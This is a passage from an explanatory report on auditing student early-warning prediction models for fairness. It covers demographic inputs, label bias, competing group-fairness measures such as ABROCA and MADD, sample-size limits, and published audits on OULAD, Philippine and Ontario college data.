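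Cohausz and colleagues report that removing the background fields changed 33% of the OULAD predictions, but they deleted the fields' terms from a finished logistic regression without retraining it. A retrained model would rely more on the study data and match the original's F1. The 33% shows that the finished model relied on the fields, but it overstates how many students would get a different result if a university left them out from the start.

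The weights a model gives its inputs matter more when staff see them, and many systems list the factors behind each prediction so that a tutor can decide what to do. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a homeless student who is often absent. Homelessness affects both attendance and the chance of graduating, so a model that includes homelessness and attendance may assign to homelessness some of the weight that would otherwise go to attendance. Attendance, which the school can do something about, then appears less important in the explanation. The paper also reports that in some real systems a single demographic variable accounts for over a quarter of the model's predictive power.

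A student's background data also stays the same when their work improves or declines. If a model raises a student's predicted risk because of their deprivation band, the increase remains after they have caught up on every assignment, and it may keep them above the cut-off as a false alarm. Conversely, if a student from a well-off area stops working, their band still holds down their predicted risk when it should be rising.

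### Predictions made at enrolment

All the experiments so far gave the model some record of students' past performance. Before teaching starts, a university may have much less of this data. In *Balancing Act*, a study of American high-school statistics students, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) say that the push for early prediction has made researchers rely heavily on demographic data.

Two studies show how well such models can predict outcomes. Both report AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen student who does badly than to a randomly chosen student who does well. Random guessing would score 0.5.

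In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* (2023), Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues predicted which of 2,457 first-year students at a private university in Japan would have a first-term grade average below 2.0, as 19% did. The inputs included gender, age, home prefecture, type of entrance exam, school grades and short tests taken on arrival. They defined an at-risk group of 315 students who had at least two of four characteristics, such as being male or coming from a low-ranked school. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.71 for this group and 0.75 for everyone else. It also underestimated the risk for students in this group whose records otherwise looked safe, which can cause a model to miss them. Adding scores for 33 non-academic skills, such as teamwork and planning, raised both AUCs by 0.01.

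In *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021), Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues studied 667 computer engineering students at a European university, 43% of whom dropped out. Their model predicted dropout from gender, age, nationality, high school type and location, and admission grade, with an AUC of 0.77. They tested it on only 258 students, so the AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way.

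These scores are respectable for models that had no data on a student's course work. But neither team trained a version without the background fields, so the scores could come mostly from school grades. In the European data, 49% of students with below-median admission grades dropped out, against 37% of the rest. Dropout rates differed little by location, at 44% for students who had attended high school in the same state as the university and 41% for those from elsewhere. They differed more by nationality, at 58% for foreign students and 41% for nationals, though foreign students were only 12% of the sample.

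Baker and colleagues cite a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that did test this by predicting college grades with and without race. The models that included race were substantially better. Baker and colleagues suggest that race may have helped there, and not in the larger American experiment, because the models had few other inputs, all from before college.

The Colombian data suggest that this exception has limits. The model in that experiment predicted an exam taken in the final year of an engineering degree, using no study data except five test scores from the end of high school. Adding 25 background fields, including parents' education and occupation, reduced the error from 14.39 to 14.28, less than 1%. If school results already account for most of the accuracy, background fields are likely to help most where a university has neither course data nor comparable school results.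 The OU is close to that position with new students because it has open entry.

On OU courses, the usefulness of demographic data relative to marks also changes as a course goes on. *Improving retention* (Wolff, Zdrahal and colleagues, 2013), from an earlier project at the university, studied three courses in art, mathematics and business, and added a demographic attribute to the model of one course with 4,397 students. Early in that course, online activity was the most useful information for predicting who would fail, followed by the demographic attribute and then assignment marks. After the third assignment, marks became more informative than the demographic attribute.

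None of these experiments isolates deprivation, disability or region. The OULAD comparison removes all three at once, along with gender, age and education. Financial need in the American study is the closest equivalent to deprivation, but it describes the student's family rather than their area. Recent OULAD studies have tended to compare errors between groups or, as Hounzinhin and colleagues did, to remove group information from inside the model. Few studies seem to delete only one of the three fields and retrain the model week by week.

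A university could run that test on its own records, but it would need to look beyond overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students have the disability flag, and 50 of those 100 fail. The model finds 25 of the 50 without the flag as an input and 30 with it, with no extra false alarms. Overall accuracy rises by half a percentage point, which would count as no difference in most of the experiments above. But the share of failing students with a declared disability whom the model misses falls from 50% to 40%.

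### When the outcome itself is biased

A gain in accuracy is not always a good sign, because the model learns from past results. If those results were unfair to some students, an attribute can improve the predictions by helping the model reproduce the unfairness. Researchers call this label bias, where the label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict.

The best-known example in this field is a demographic attribute that Wolff and colleagues added to their model. They did not name it in the paper because it was sensitive, but according to Baker and colleagues, the team revealed during questions at the conference that it was race. Among students with identical marks and participation, race helped predict who would get a lower course grade, and students from a historically disadvantaged group tended to get the lower grades. The team took this as evidence that race improved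 prediction. Baker and colleagues see it as a clear case of a model learning instructors' biased decisions, and they argue that telling those same instructors that such students are at greater risk would not solve the problem.

The published results are less clear-cut. The model predicted whether students would pass or fail the course, and the improvement was small. Converted into counts for every 100 students who failed, the figures are:

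| Prediction made at | Failing students found, without the attribute | Found, with it | False alarms, without it | False alarms, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second assignment | 21 | 23 | 8 | 14 |
| Third assignment | 37 | 37 | 20 | 16 |
| Fourth assignment | 33 | 35 | 12 | 15 |

At the second assignment, adding the attribute let the model identify two more failing students but raised about six more false alarms. At the third, it identified no more failing students but raised about four fewer false alarms. Biased marking could produce a pattern like this, but so could other things. The final result also depended on later assignments and an exam, and the model did not have those marks. Students with equal marks so far might do differently in the later work because of money, caring duties or poorer support. The attribute would then be predicting real difficulties that a phone call might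 help with.

Cohausz and colleagues (2024) explain that the effect of removing an attribute depends on why it improves accuracy. If group membership directly affects the recorded result, as it does when markers treat students differently, removing the attribute makes the model less accurate but fairer, and the lost accuracy is not worth having. But the attribute may instead correct a misleading input. Clicks, for example, depend both on how hard a student works and on whether they have a laptop at home. Twenty clicks from a student who shares a library computer may represent as much work as sixty from someone with their own. If the recorded results are fair, a model that includes the student's circumstances can allow for this. Removing that information makes the model less accurate and more likely to wrongly flag students who have poor access to a computer. Some of the wrongly flagged students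 whom the OU interviewed were in this position.

Cohausz and colleagues advise that if leaving out these inputs lowers accuracy, the recorded outcome is probably biased. That seems too quick, since their own account includes a case where accuracy falls and the outcome is not biased. Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the outcome is biased, but a university can check by having staff re-mark a sample of past work without names or student details. If the gap between groups shrinks, the original marking contributed to it, and some of the model's apparent misses and false alarms were marking errors.

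## How is unfairness between groups measured?

A fairness audit compares a model's flags, errors or risk scores across groups of students. Computer scientists have proposed more than 20 ways to do this (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*). A model can look fair on some measures and unfair on others. The six that matter most for early-warning models are flag rates, miss rates, false-alarm rates, calibration, ABROCA and MADD.

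An invented example helps to compare them. Groups A and B have 1,000 students each. In group A 40% fail or leave, and in group B 20% do. They could be students from more and less deprived areas. One model flags students in both groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fail or leave | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged, and fail or leave | 300 | 150 |
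| False alarms | 200 | 100 |
| Misses | 100 | 50 |

### Flags and errors at one cut-off

The simplest comparison is between flag rates:

flag rate = flagged students ÷ all students in the group

Here the rates are 50% and 25%. Some audits require equal flag rates, a rule called statistical or demographic parity. The rule ignores whether the flags are correct, so a university could satisfy it by flagging the right students in group A and picking students at random in group B. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, object that it can also block useful help. Women drop out of some online data science courses more often than men, and a model that must flag both at the same rate could not direct more support to women. The rule makes most sense when the recorded results are themselves unfair, because the other error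 measures assume those results are correct.

Audits can instead require equal miss rates or equal false-alarm rates, which do depend on what happened to each student. The miss rate is 25% in both groups (100 of 400 failing students in group A and 50 of 200 in group B). The false-alarm rate is 33.3% in group A (200 of 600 succeeding students) and 12.5% in group B (100 of 800). If failure is the positive outcome, equal miss rates are called "equal opportunity", and "equalised odds" requires both rates to match. Le Quy and colleagues treat passing as positive, so their "equal opportunity" compares false alarms and their "predictive equality" compares misses.

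They illustrate the measures with 46 women and 54 men, of whom ten women and ten men fail. The model misses four of the failing women and five of the failing men, so a difference of one student produces a gap of 10 percentage points. They report a statistical parity gap of 3.2 points, calculated from the numbers who actually passed. Their own formula uses the numbers predicted to pass, which give a gap of 1.4 points.

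These rates describe a single cut-off, so the gaps can change if the university finds money for more phone calls and lowers the cut-off. They also count every error equally. With a cut-off of 50%, a failing student given a 49% risk counts as one miss, the same as a failing student given 5%. A useless model can also pass every test described so far. If it flags nobody, both groups have a flag rate of 0%, a false-alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. When Le Quy and colleagues tested a fairness-adjusted model on American law students, its gaps on these measures were all zero, and its accuracy was the same as if it had predicted that everyone passes.

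Audits sometimes also compare precision, the share of flagged students who fail or leave. It is 60% in both groups here. Equal precision means a tutor can take a flag equally seriously whichever group the student comes from, but precision does not count students who fail or leave without being flagged.

### Comparing the risk scores

Calibration within groups means that a risk score is equally accurate for each group. For every score s:

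share of group A's students with score s who fail = share of group B's students with score s who fail = s

Suppose a model gives some students in groups A and B a 30% risk of failing. If 30% of those in group B fail but 45% of those in group A do, the model is miscalibrated for group A. It understates their risk, and staff who trust the scores will call too few of them. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 45% of disabled students fail and a model gives each of them a 45% risk, its scores are perfectly calibrated for that group but can't help staff decide which disabled students to call.

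Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision either. With a cut-off of 50%, the flagged students might mostly have risks near 80% in group A and near 55% in group B. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, about 80% of the flags in group A are correct and about 55% in group B.

ABROCA, short for Absolute Between-ROC Area, compares how well a model ranks students in each group. Gardner and colleagues introduced it because analysts often don't know which cut-off a university will use. A ROC curve shows the share of failing students whom the model flags (100% minus the miss rate) at each false-alarm rate, as the cut-off moves from strict to loose. The area under the curve is the AUC. For ABROCA, analysts draw a curve for each group and measure the area between them:

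ABROCA = ∫₀¹ | ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t) | dt

Here t is the false-alarm rate. A value of 0 means that the curves are identical, and the value can't exceed 0.5 if the model does better than guessing at every point for both groups. Subtracting one AUC from the other is simpler but can hide gaps between the curves, which cancel out if the model ranks group A better at strict cut-offs and group B better at loose ones. Gardner and colleagues examined a business course where the curves for men and women crossed at four points, the only points at which both groups could have the same false-alarm and miss rates.

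However, a ROC curve depends only on how the model ranks students within a group. If a model added 20 points to every disabled student's risk, their order and ABROCA would stay the same, but the model would flag many more of them. Suppose two groups have identical curves, on which the model can find 50% of failing students at a false-alarm rate of 10%, or 75% at a rate of 25%. A shared cut-off might put group A at the first point and group B at the second. ABROCA would be zero, but the model would miss 50% of group A's failing students and only 25% of group B's.

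ABROCA also gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including cut-offs that would mean phoning nearly every student. Gardner and colleagues suggest computing it only over the range a university might use. ABROCA takes absolute values, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. An analyst can reduce it to zero without helping either group, by adding random noise to the predictions for the group that the model ranks better.

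MADD, the Model Absolute Density Distance, compares the scores without using the students' results. Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins and find the share of each group's students whose scores fall in each bin:

MADD = Σₖ | share of group A in bin k − share of group B in bin k |

MADD runs from 0, when the two groups' score distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no bin in common. Suppose group A has 50% low, 30% medium and 20% high risk scores, and group B has 70%, 20% and 10%. Then MADD is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Half of that, 0.2, is the share of one group whose scores would have to change for the distributions to match.

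Verger's team deliberately left actual results out of MADD, which they designed for cases where past marks or decisions may reflect hidden bias. In a later paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*, they say that auditors should use a measure based on errors when a difference between the groups' scores is acceptable. In such cases, MADD penalises accuracy. A model that predicted every result in groups A and B perfectly would give a risk of 1 to 40% of one group and 20% of the other, so its MADD would be 0.4, while a model that gave everyone the same score would have a MADD of 0, the best possible value.

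ABROCA and MADD can therefore lead to different judgements of the same model. On one OULAD course, Verger and colleagues found an ABROCA of 0.03 between deprivation groups for both a logistic regression and a decision tree, but MADDs of 1.85 and 0.85 respectively. The paper reverses the deprivation labels, as Opoku and colleagues did. Correcting the labels would leave both measures unchanged but reverse the paper's conclusion about which group the models penalise.

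All of these measures describe groups, so a model can satisfy them and still treat an individual badly. Counterfactual fairness instead requires that a student's prediction would stay the same if their disability status, and everything that follows from it, were different. To test this, analysts have to assume a causal diagram of how disability affects study. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) applied the idea to OULAD and found that a counterfactually fair model differed little from one that left out the disability flag.

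### Why the measures conflict

In the example, the model's precision and miss rate are equal across groups, but its false-alarm rates are far apart. Better modelling can't fix this while the precision and miss rate stay where they are. Call the base rate p, the precision q and the miss rate m. In a group of N students, the model correctly flags p(1 − m)N. For each correct flag it raises (1 − q)/q false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N students who succeed gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

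false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × (1 − m)

- Group A: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 33.3%
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 12.5%

The groups differ only in p, but that is enough to make group A's false-alarm rate more than two and a half times group B's. To lower group A's rate to 12.5% at the same precision, the university would have to accept a miss rate of 72% for that group, so the model would miss about 288 of its 400 failing students instead of 100. Alternatively, the university could raise group B's false-alarm rate to 33.3% by flagging 167 more students who would have succeeded, but group B's precision would then fall from 60% to 36%. A model that ranked group A's students much better could keep their miss rate at 25% with only 75 false alarms, but group A's precision would then be 80%, no longer equal to group B's.

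Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether American criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk label. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the score's precision was the same for both groups. Both findings can be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

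Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before a cut-off is set. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, students who fail have the same average score in both groups, and students who succeed also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same failure rate or the model predicts perfectly.

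In a calibrated model, a group's average predicted risk of failure equals its actual failure rate. Suppose succeeding students have an average predicted risk of 0.2 in both groups. If 60% of students in group A succeed, its failing students must average 0.7 to bring the group's average to 0.4. If 80% succeed in group B, its failing students must average 0.2, the same as its succeeding students, to keep the group's average at 0.2.

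Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the gap in base rates. If 42% of disabled students fail and 40% of others do, the same precision and miss rate as in the example give false-alarm rates of 36.2% and 33.3%. A model might therefore come close to satisfying every measure when audited by disability but be unable to do so when audited by deprivation.

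### Which error matters more?

Chouldechova also calculated how groups are affected when a high-risk label brings a heavier penalty. Among people with the same outcome, the expected difference in penalty between groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their chances of getting the label. The same calculation works for a benefit, and she notes that some risk scores exist to direct help. If a flag brings only a useful phone call, the model in the example helps failing students equally, since 75% in each group get a call. Group A's succeeding students get more calls they didn't need, but these take only a few minutes each, so the miss rate matters most in this case.

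The comparison changes if a flag limits a student's opportunities. Verger's team list decisions that might follow a prediction, such as steering a student to another course, offering less support or not considering them for a scholarship. In that case, students in group A who go on to succeed are over two and a half times as likely as those in group B to be harmed by a mistaken flag. Students who go on to fail may also be harmed, so the overall flag rates of 50% and 25% matter too. Gardner and colleagues describe a dropout prediction as neither good nor bad in itself, which is true only until someone acts on it.

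If the scores are calibrated, a university can turn its judgement about the two errors into a cut-off. Let M be the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false alarm. Flagging a student with risk r is worthwhile when r × M is greater than (1 − r) × F, so the cut-off is

F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the university should flag everyone with a risk above 17%. If the two are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, and if a false alarm is three times as harmful, it rises to 75%. People disagree widely about such ratios. Chouldechova cites estimates from criminal justice that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

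A university that sets its cut-off by budget still chooses, even if unintentionally, how to weigh missing a student who needs help against raising a false alarm. The Open University used to flag students whose predicted chance of success was below 56%, which implies that a miss is only about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio seems low, given that flagged students received supportive phone calls.

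When the number of calls is limited, a false alarm in one group can also cause a miss in the other, because it uses up a call. In the example, the university makes 750 calls, 300 of them to students who would have succeeded, and 150 failing students get no call.

The error rates don't determine the values of M and F. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which used data from an Ontario college to study early-warning systems, acknowledges that its metrics can't measure how students experience being flagged "at-risk".

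### How many students does an estimate need?

All the calculations so far treat the rates as exact, but an audit estimates them from the students it has. Take a cohort of 1,000 in which 9.8% have a declared disability, as in the OULAD sample that Opoku and colleagues used, and 40% fail or leave. There are 98 disabled students, and about 39 of them fail. If the model misses 25% of those 39, the usual 95% margin of error is

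1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.136

or about 14 points either way. The true miss rate could plausibly be 11% or 39%. For the roughly 361 failing students without a declared disability, the margin is 4.5 points. An audit of this cohort could easily overlook a gap of 10 points between the groups, or report one that doesn't exist. Narrowing the disabled students' margin to 5 points would take about 288 failing disabled students, which means a cohort of more than 7,000.

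The problem is much worse for disability within one region. If a tenth of the cohort lives in the region, about ten students there have a declared disability and four of them fail. The miss rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the true rate is 25%, the audit would find no misses 32% of the time and a miss rate of 50% or more 26% of the time. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, find that such coarseness distorts comparisons between groups of very different sizes. Even the full OULAD dataset is barely large enough. If an analyst tests a model on 30% of the records, an average region contributes only about 39 failing students with a declared disability, the same number as in the whole cohort of 1,000.

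ABROCA also adds up absolute differences, so chance can only push it up from zero. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated models that were equally good for two groups of equal size, running each setting 1,000 times. The median ABROCA should have been zero, but it was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The values were even more inflated when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data. A published ABROCA of 0.03 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many students it came from.

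*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a test of whether a measured ABROCA could be due to chance. The analyst shuffles the group labels at random many times, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. The test is sound but needs a lot of data. With 1,000 test students in two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the groups' AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. Detecting a gap of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 students. With a 90/10 split, which is close to the split for declared disability, the chance of detecting even a 0.1 gap stayed low with 2,000 students. Borchers suggests that universities may have to pool their data.

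MADD seems to have a similar problem. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students* (Švábenský, Verger and colleagues, 2024) compared each region's students with everyone else. MADD was 0.14 for the 4,816 students in metropolitan Manila and 0.55 for the 49 who were abroad, although the model's AUC was almost the same for both groups. The small number of students abroad could explain much of that difference, since 49 scores spread over many bins can't match a smooth distribution. Wider bins reduce the problem but make the comparison coarser. For 98 disabled students and 902 others, the formula from Verger's team gives a width of up to about 0.26, or only four bins.

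Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, recommend that auditors report confidence intervals, use at least two measures and stop sorting models into biased and unbiased. They advise against relying on p-values, because a non-significant result from a small group is easy to misread as proof of fairness. They suggest estimating the interval by bootstrapping, in which the analyst many times draws a new sample of the same size from the existing students, allowing the same student to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the gap to see how much it varies. They also warn that a chance result could persuade a university that its model is biased against the majority, and that correcting this nonexistent bias would harm the minority.

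ABROCA is never negative, so its bootstrap interval will almost always lie above zero, even for a fair model. Dang and colleagues therefore report a bootstrap interval to show uncertainty but use shuffled labels to test whether a gap is real. They also resample whole students, because answers from the same student are not independent. An OULAD audit should do the same for students who registered for two courses.

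Comparing many regions also raises the risk of false findings. If an analyst tests 13 regions separately at the usual 5% level and the model is fair to all of them, the chance of at least one false finding is about 49%. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), a protocol for auditing decisions about people in places, also rejects any fixed limit on acceptable gaps. The auditor states what a fair system would look like, simulates results under that assumption for the actual population, and then checks whether the observed gap is unusually large. According to the protocol, a large gap is evidence of a disparity that follows the protected group's geography, but it does not prove what caused it.

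### Missing data and overlapping groups

Audits often leave out students with missing data. Švábenský and colleagues trained their models on all 5,986 students but left 272 out of the bias check because their locations were missing. Verger and colleagues removed the 4% of OULAD records without a deprivation band and the 24% of students who withdrew, so their audit can't show how often the models would have missed students who withdrew.

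A better approach is to report students with missing data as a separate group and calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose a model misses 25 of 100 failing students in the most deprived band, and 6 of another 10 failing students whose band is unknown. If only those 6 belong in the most deprived band, the band's miss rate is 31 out of 106, or 29%. If only the other 4 belong there, it is 25 out of 104, or 24%. The true rate must lie between these two figures, so the missing data make little difference here.

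Auditors can't calculate a separate miss rate for students with undeclared disabilities, because the data records them as having no disability. If the model misses these students often, the gap in miss rates between disabled and non-disabled students looks smaller than it is.

Overlapping groups can conceal a gap completely. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of 100 failing students the model missed:

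| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared disability | 40 | 10 | 50 of 200 |
| No declared disability | 10 | 40 | 50 of 200 |
| All students | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 100 of 400 |

A model can have the same 25% miss rate for disabled and non-disabled students, and for students in the North and the South, but still miss 40% of failing disabled students in the North and only 10% in the South. Only an audit that combines disability and region would find this, and the combined groups have the fewest students.

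Merging categories makes groups larger, as when Švábenský and colleagues reduced 18 locations to five, but it can hide unfairness to one of the merged categories. Pooling several years of data enlarges groups while keeping categories separate, but it is only reliable if the model and the student intake haven't changed much. Analysts can also blend a small group's result with that of a larger one. If the model missed two of four failing disabled students in a region, and 25% of failing disabled students overall, adding ten imaginary students at the overall rate gives (2 + 2.5) ÷ 14, or 32%. This is usually a safer estimate than 50%, but blending also pulls a region's result towards the average even when the region has a serious problem, so the audit should publish the original count next to the estimate.

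## What have fairness audits found?

Few universities publish records that include both deprivation and disability, so most audits of these attributes use OULAD. On that dataset, models tend to flag students with a declared disability more often than other students, largely because more of them fail or leave. There is less evidence on deprivation, and it is harder to interpret. A large audit in the Philippines found that models worked about equally well in every region. The widest gaps were in a Canadian college's own system, between men and women and between younger and older students.

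### Students with a declared disability

In *Fairness in Learning Analytics*, Riazy, Simbeck and Schreck (2020) trained several models on OULAD to predict which students would pass. The inputs included gender, declared disability, logins, clicks and the number of assignments submitted. For each model, they divided the share of students with a declared disability who were predicted to pass by the same share for other students. A ratio of 1 means the model predicted a pass equally often for both groups. Under American hiring guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact.

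The table shows the results for four standard models. The last column converts the ratios into flags, assuming that half of the other students pass (close to the OULAD average) and that each model flags half of them.

| | Ratio | Per 100 students with a declared disability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results in the test data | 0.77 | 62 fail or leave |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 60 flagged |
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 63 flagged |
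| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.67 | 67 flagged |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 58 flagged |

Logistic regression reproduced the gap in the actual results almost exactly. Naive Bayes flagged about five more students than failed or left, so at least that many of its flags were false alarms. The neural network flagged three or four too few and must have missed at least that many students. A perfect model would have a ratio of 0.77, which would break the 80% rule.

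Riazy and colleagues call the low ratios unfair because the models predicted failure more often for students with a declared disability. But if the only consequence of a flag is an offer of help, a model with a ratio of 1 would have to miss many disabled students who needed that help.

Some of the differences between the models may be due to chance. The team split the students at random into training and test data, with a new split for each run, yet the ratio of actual pass rates was 0.84 in the training data and 0.77 in the test data. If the test set held a fifth of the records, only about 630 of them came from students with a declared disability, which gives the ratio a margin of error of about ±0.08.

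The models' accuracy is also suspiciously high. Logistic regression was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 75% for the one Opoku and colleagues trained on OULAD. Total logins and submitted assignments nearly determine the outcome if they cover the whole course, but by then it is too late to help anyone. A model that is nearly always right makes few errors that could fall unequally on different groups, so these results are a poor guide to how fair predictions would be in the third week of a course. An earlier paper from the same group, *Predictive Algorithms in Learning Analytics and their Fairness* (Riazy and Simbeck, 2019), also found that models with satisfactory accuracy performed differently for students with disabilities.

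Opoku and colleagues' logistic regression made many more errors. Among 25,690 students, it missed about 3,300 (30%) of the 11,039 who failed or left, and wrongly flagged about 3,100 (21%) of the 14,651 who passed. Among students who passed, those with a declared disability were less likely than others to be predicted to pass, so their false-alarm rate was above the 21% average. Opoku and colleagues call this a clear disparity but show it only in a chart.

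For disability, the team discusses only this rate, although they consider missing a failing student the more harmful error. A model that gives a group higher risk scores usually misses fewer of that group's failing students. Disabled students who failed may therefore have been more likely to be flagged than other students who failed, which would have helped them if the flag led to useful support.

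Bayer and colleagues at the Open University used records from 35,067 students and evaluated their models on 32,538. They compared AUC, false positives and false negatives by ethnicity, gender and disability. According to a summary by Švábenský and colleagues, predictions were slightly better for the majority group in every comparison. Bayer's team expected separate models for each group to help, but they improved neither accuracy nor fairness.

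One likely reason is the small size of some groups. Another is that a separate model has little new to learn if missing an assignment signals trouble for disabled and non-disabled students alike. The gap could instead come from factors that none of the compared models had as inputs, such as a flare-up of a long-term condition.

### Students from deprived areas

Opoku and colleagues' model wrongly flagged slightly fewer passing students from the group they called privileged. Their stated labels are reversed, so this would mean that false alarms fell slightly more often on students from better-off areas. That would be odd, because students from deprived areas fail more often, and a model that has learned this would normally wrongly flag more of them. The team's code may have had the labels the right way round, with only the paper's description reversing them, or the gap may be too small to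 mean anything. The paper gives no figures for the two groups, so a reader can't tell which.

In the earlier of the two MADD studies, Verger and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 19,964 OULAD registrations. The inputs were gender, age, disability, deprivation band, previous education, earlier attempts, credits and total clicks. On one course, their logistic regression had a low ABROCA between deprivation groups but a MADD of 1.85.

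Logistic regression could produce this pattern because it turns a yes/no input into the same upward or downward adjustment for every student in the deprived group. This shifts the group's scores without changing the order of students within it.

A MADD of 1.85 means that about 92% of one group would need different scores for the two distributions to match, but the changes could be small. Suppose a model gives every student from a deprived area a risk between 30% and 34%, and everyone else a risk between 24% and 28%. With bins one percentage point wide, MADD is 2, the worst possible value. With a cut-off of 50%, the model flags nobody, but with a cut-off of 29% it flags every student from a deprived area and nobody else. MADD is the same in both cases, so a university has to check its own cut-off to see whether the difference affects students.

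Verger's team also found no direct relationship between imbalances in the data and unfairness in the models, on either measure. Models trained on the same records differed in how they treated groups and in which attribute had the largest gap. A university therefore can't assume that its model is fair to deprived students just because a different model passed an audit on the same data. *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness* (Verger, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, repeated the OULAD audit with a calculated bin width instead of one set by hand.

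Because MADD ignores students' results, it can't show how many failing students from deprived areas a model would miss.

### Students in different regions

Švábenský and colleagues studied 5,986 students at Ateneo de Manila University in the Philippines. Covid lockdowns had moved all teaching online, and students were working from home in regions with very different incomes and internet speeds. The team expected these differences to make predictions of student outcomes less reliable for some regions.

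The team turned 48.7 million log records from three semesters into 27 inputs describing what students did on the course website, such as how many files they opened, how many assignments they handed in on time and how long they left between visits. The models predicted whether a student's next grade on an assignment or quiz would be below the average for the whole dataset, as about 36% of the 211,945 grades were. The team worked out each student's region from where they most often logged in, and used it only to check the results, not as an input.

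The best of the five models, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), produced these results:

| Region | Students | AUC | MADD against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Manila | 4,816 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Rest of Luzon | 580 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Mindanao | 138 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Visayas | 131 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Abroad | 49 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The model ranked students about equally well in every region. MADD rises as the groups get smaller, which is what chance alone would produce. The team concluded there was no evidence of unfairness to any region.

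The study did not report misses and false alarms by region, but large gaps seem unlikely. Grades were distributed similarly across the regions, the model ranked students equally well in each, and scores in the larger groups had much the same spread. A shared cut-off would therefore produce similar error rates. The evidence is weaker for the three smallest groups. In Mindanao, the AUC varied by about 0.04 between the ten rounds of testing, so a real gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could have gone unnoticed.

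Weaker models also scored better on MADD here. Logistic regression had the lowest average MADD of the five models, at 0.23, but its AUC was only 0.62. The random forest averaged 0.30. A university choosing by MADD alone would have picked a model that is much worse at finding struggling students in every region.

Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to British or Australian universities. It covers only students with enough internet access to appear in the logs, so it misses anyone whose connection was too poor to study at all. Region was also not an input, so the study didn't test what happens when a model uses a region code directly, as some OULAD models do. Švábenský's team cite an American study of models that detected schoolchildren's emotions from their use of software. Those models worked worse when researchers trained them on pupils from one kind of area (urban,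 suburban or rural) and used them on pupils from another.

### A college's own system, stage by stage

Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, uses a model to sort new students into three risk bands. McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, rebuilt that model from the college's own training data and design documents. Their version is a close copy of the live system, and they had no data on what staff did with the predictions.

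The records cover 102,353 students from 2011 to 2019. The college has one model for domestic students and another for international students. Both use XGBoost and 45 inputs available when a student enrols, including age, gender, funding status and whether the student is the first in their family to go to college. The college had no usable data on disability or ethnicity. The audit's "residency" comparison is between domestic and international students, so it doesn't cover regions within Canada.

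The paper treats success as the positive class, so a false positive is a miss (the model predicted success for a student who was unsuccessful) and a false negative is a false alarm (it predicted failure for a student who succeeded). Students are successful if they complete their programme in the time allowed. All others count as unsuccessful, including those who transfer to another college, so some of the misses below may be students who left for a better course and needed no help.

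The training data already contained differences between groups. Among domestic students, 73% of women and 59% of men completed their programme. Completion was higher among international students, at 89% for women and 82% for men, and older students did better than those aged 20 or under. The models learned these patterns, and the college then turned the models' scores into bands.

| Stage | Women | Men |
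|---|---|---|
| Domestic students who don't complete | 27% | 41% |
| Domestic: misses by the model | 32% | 23% |
| Domestic: false alarms by the model | 10% | 17% |
| International: misses by the model | 26% | 18% |
| International: false alarms by the model | 5% | 8% |
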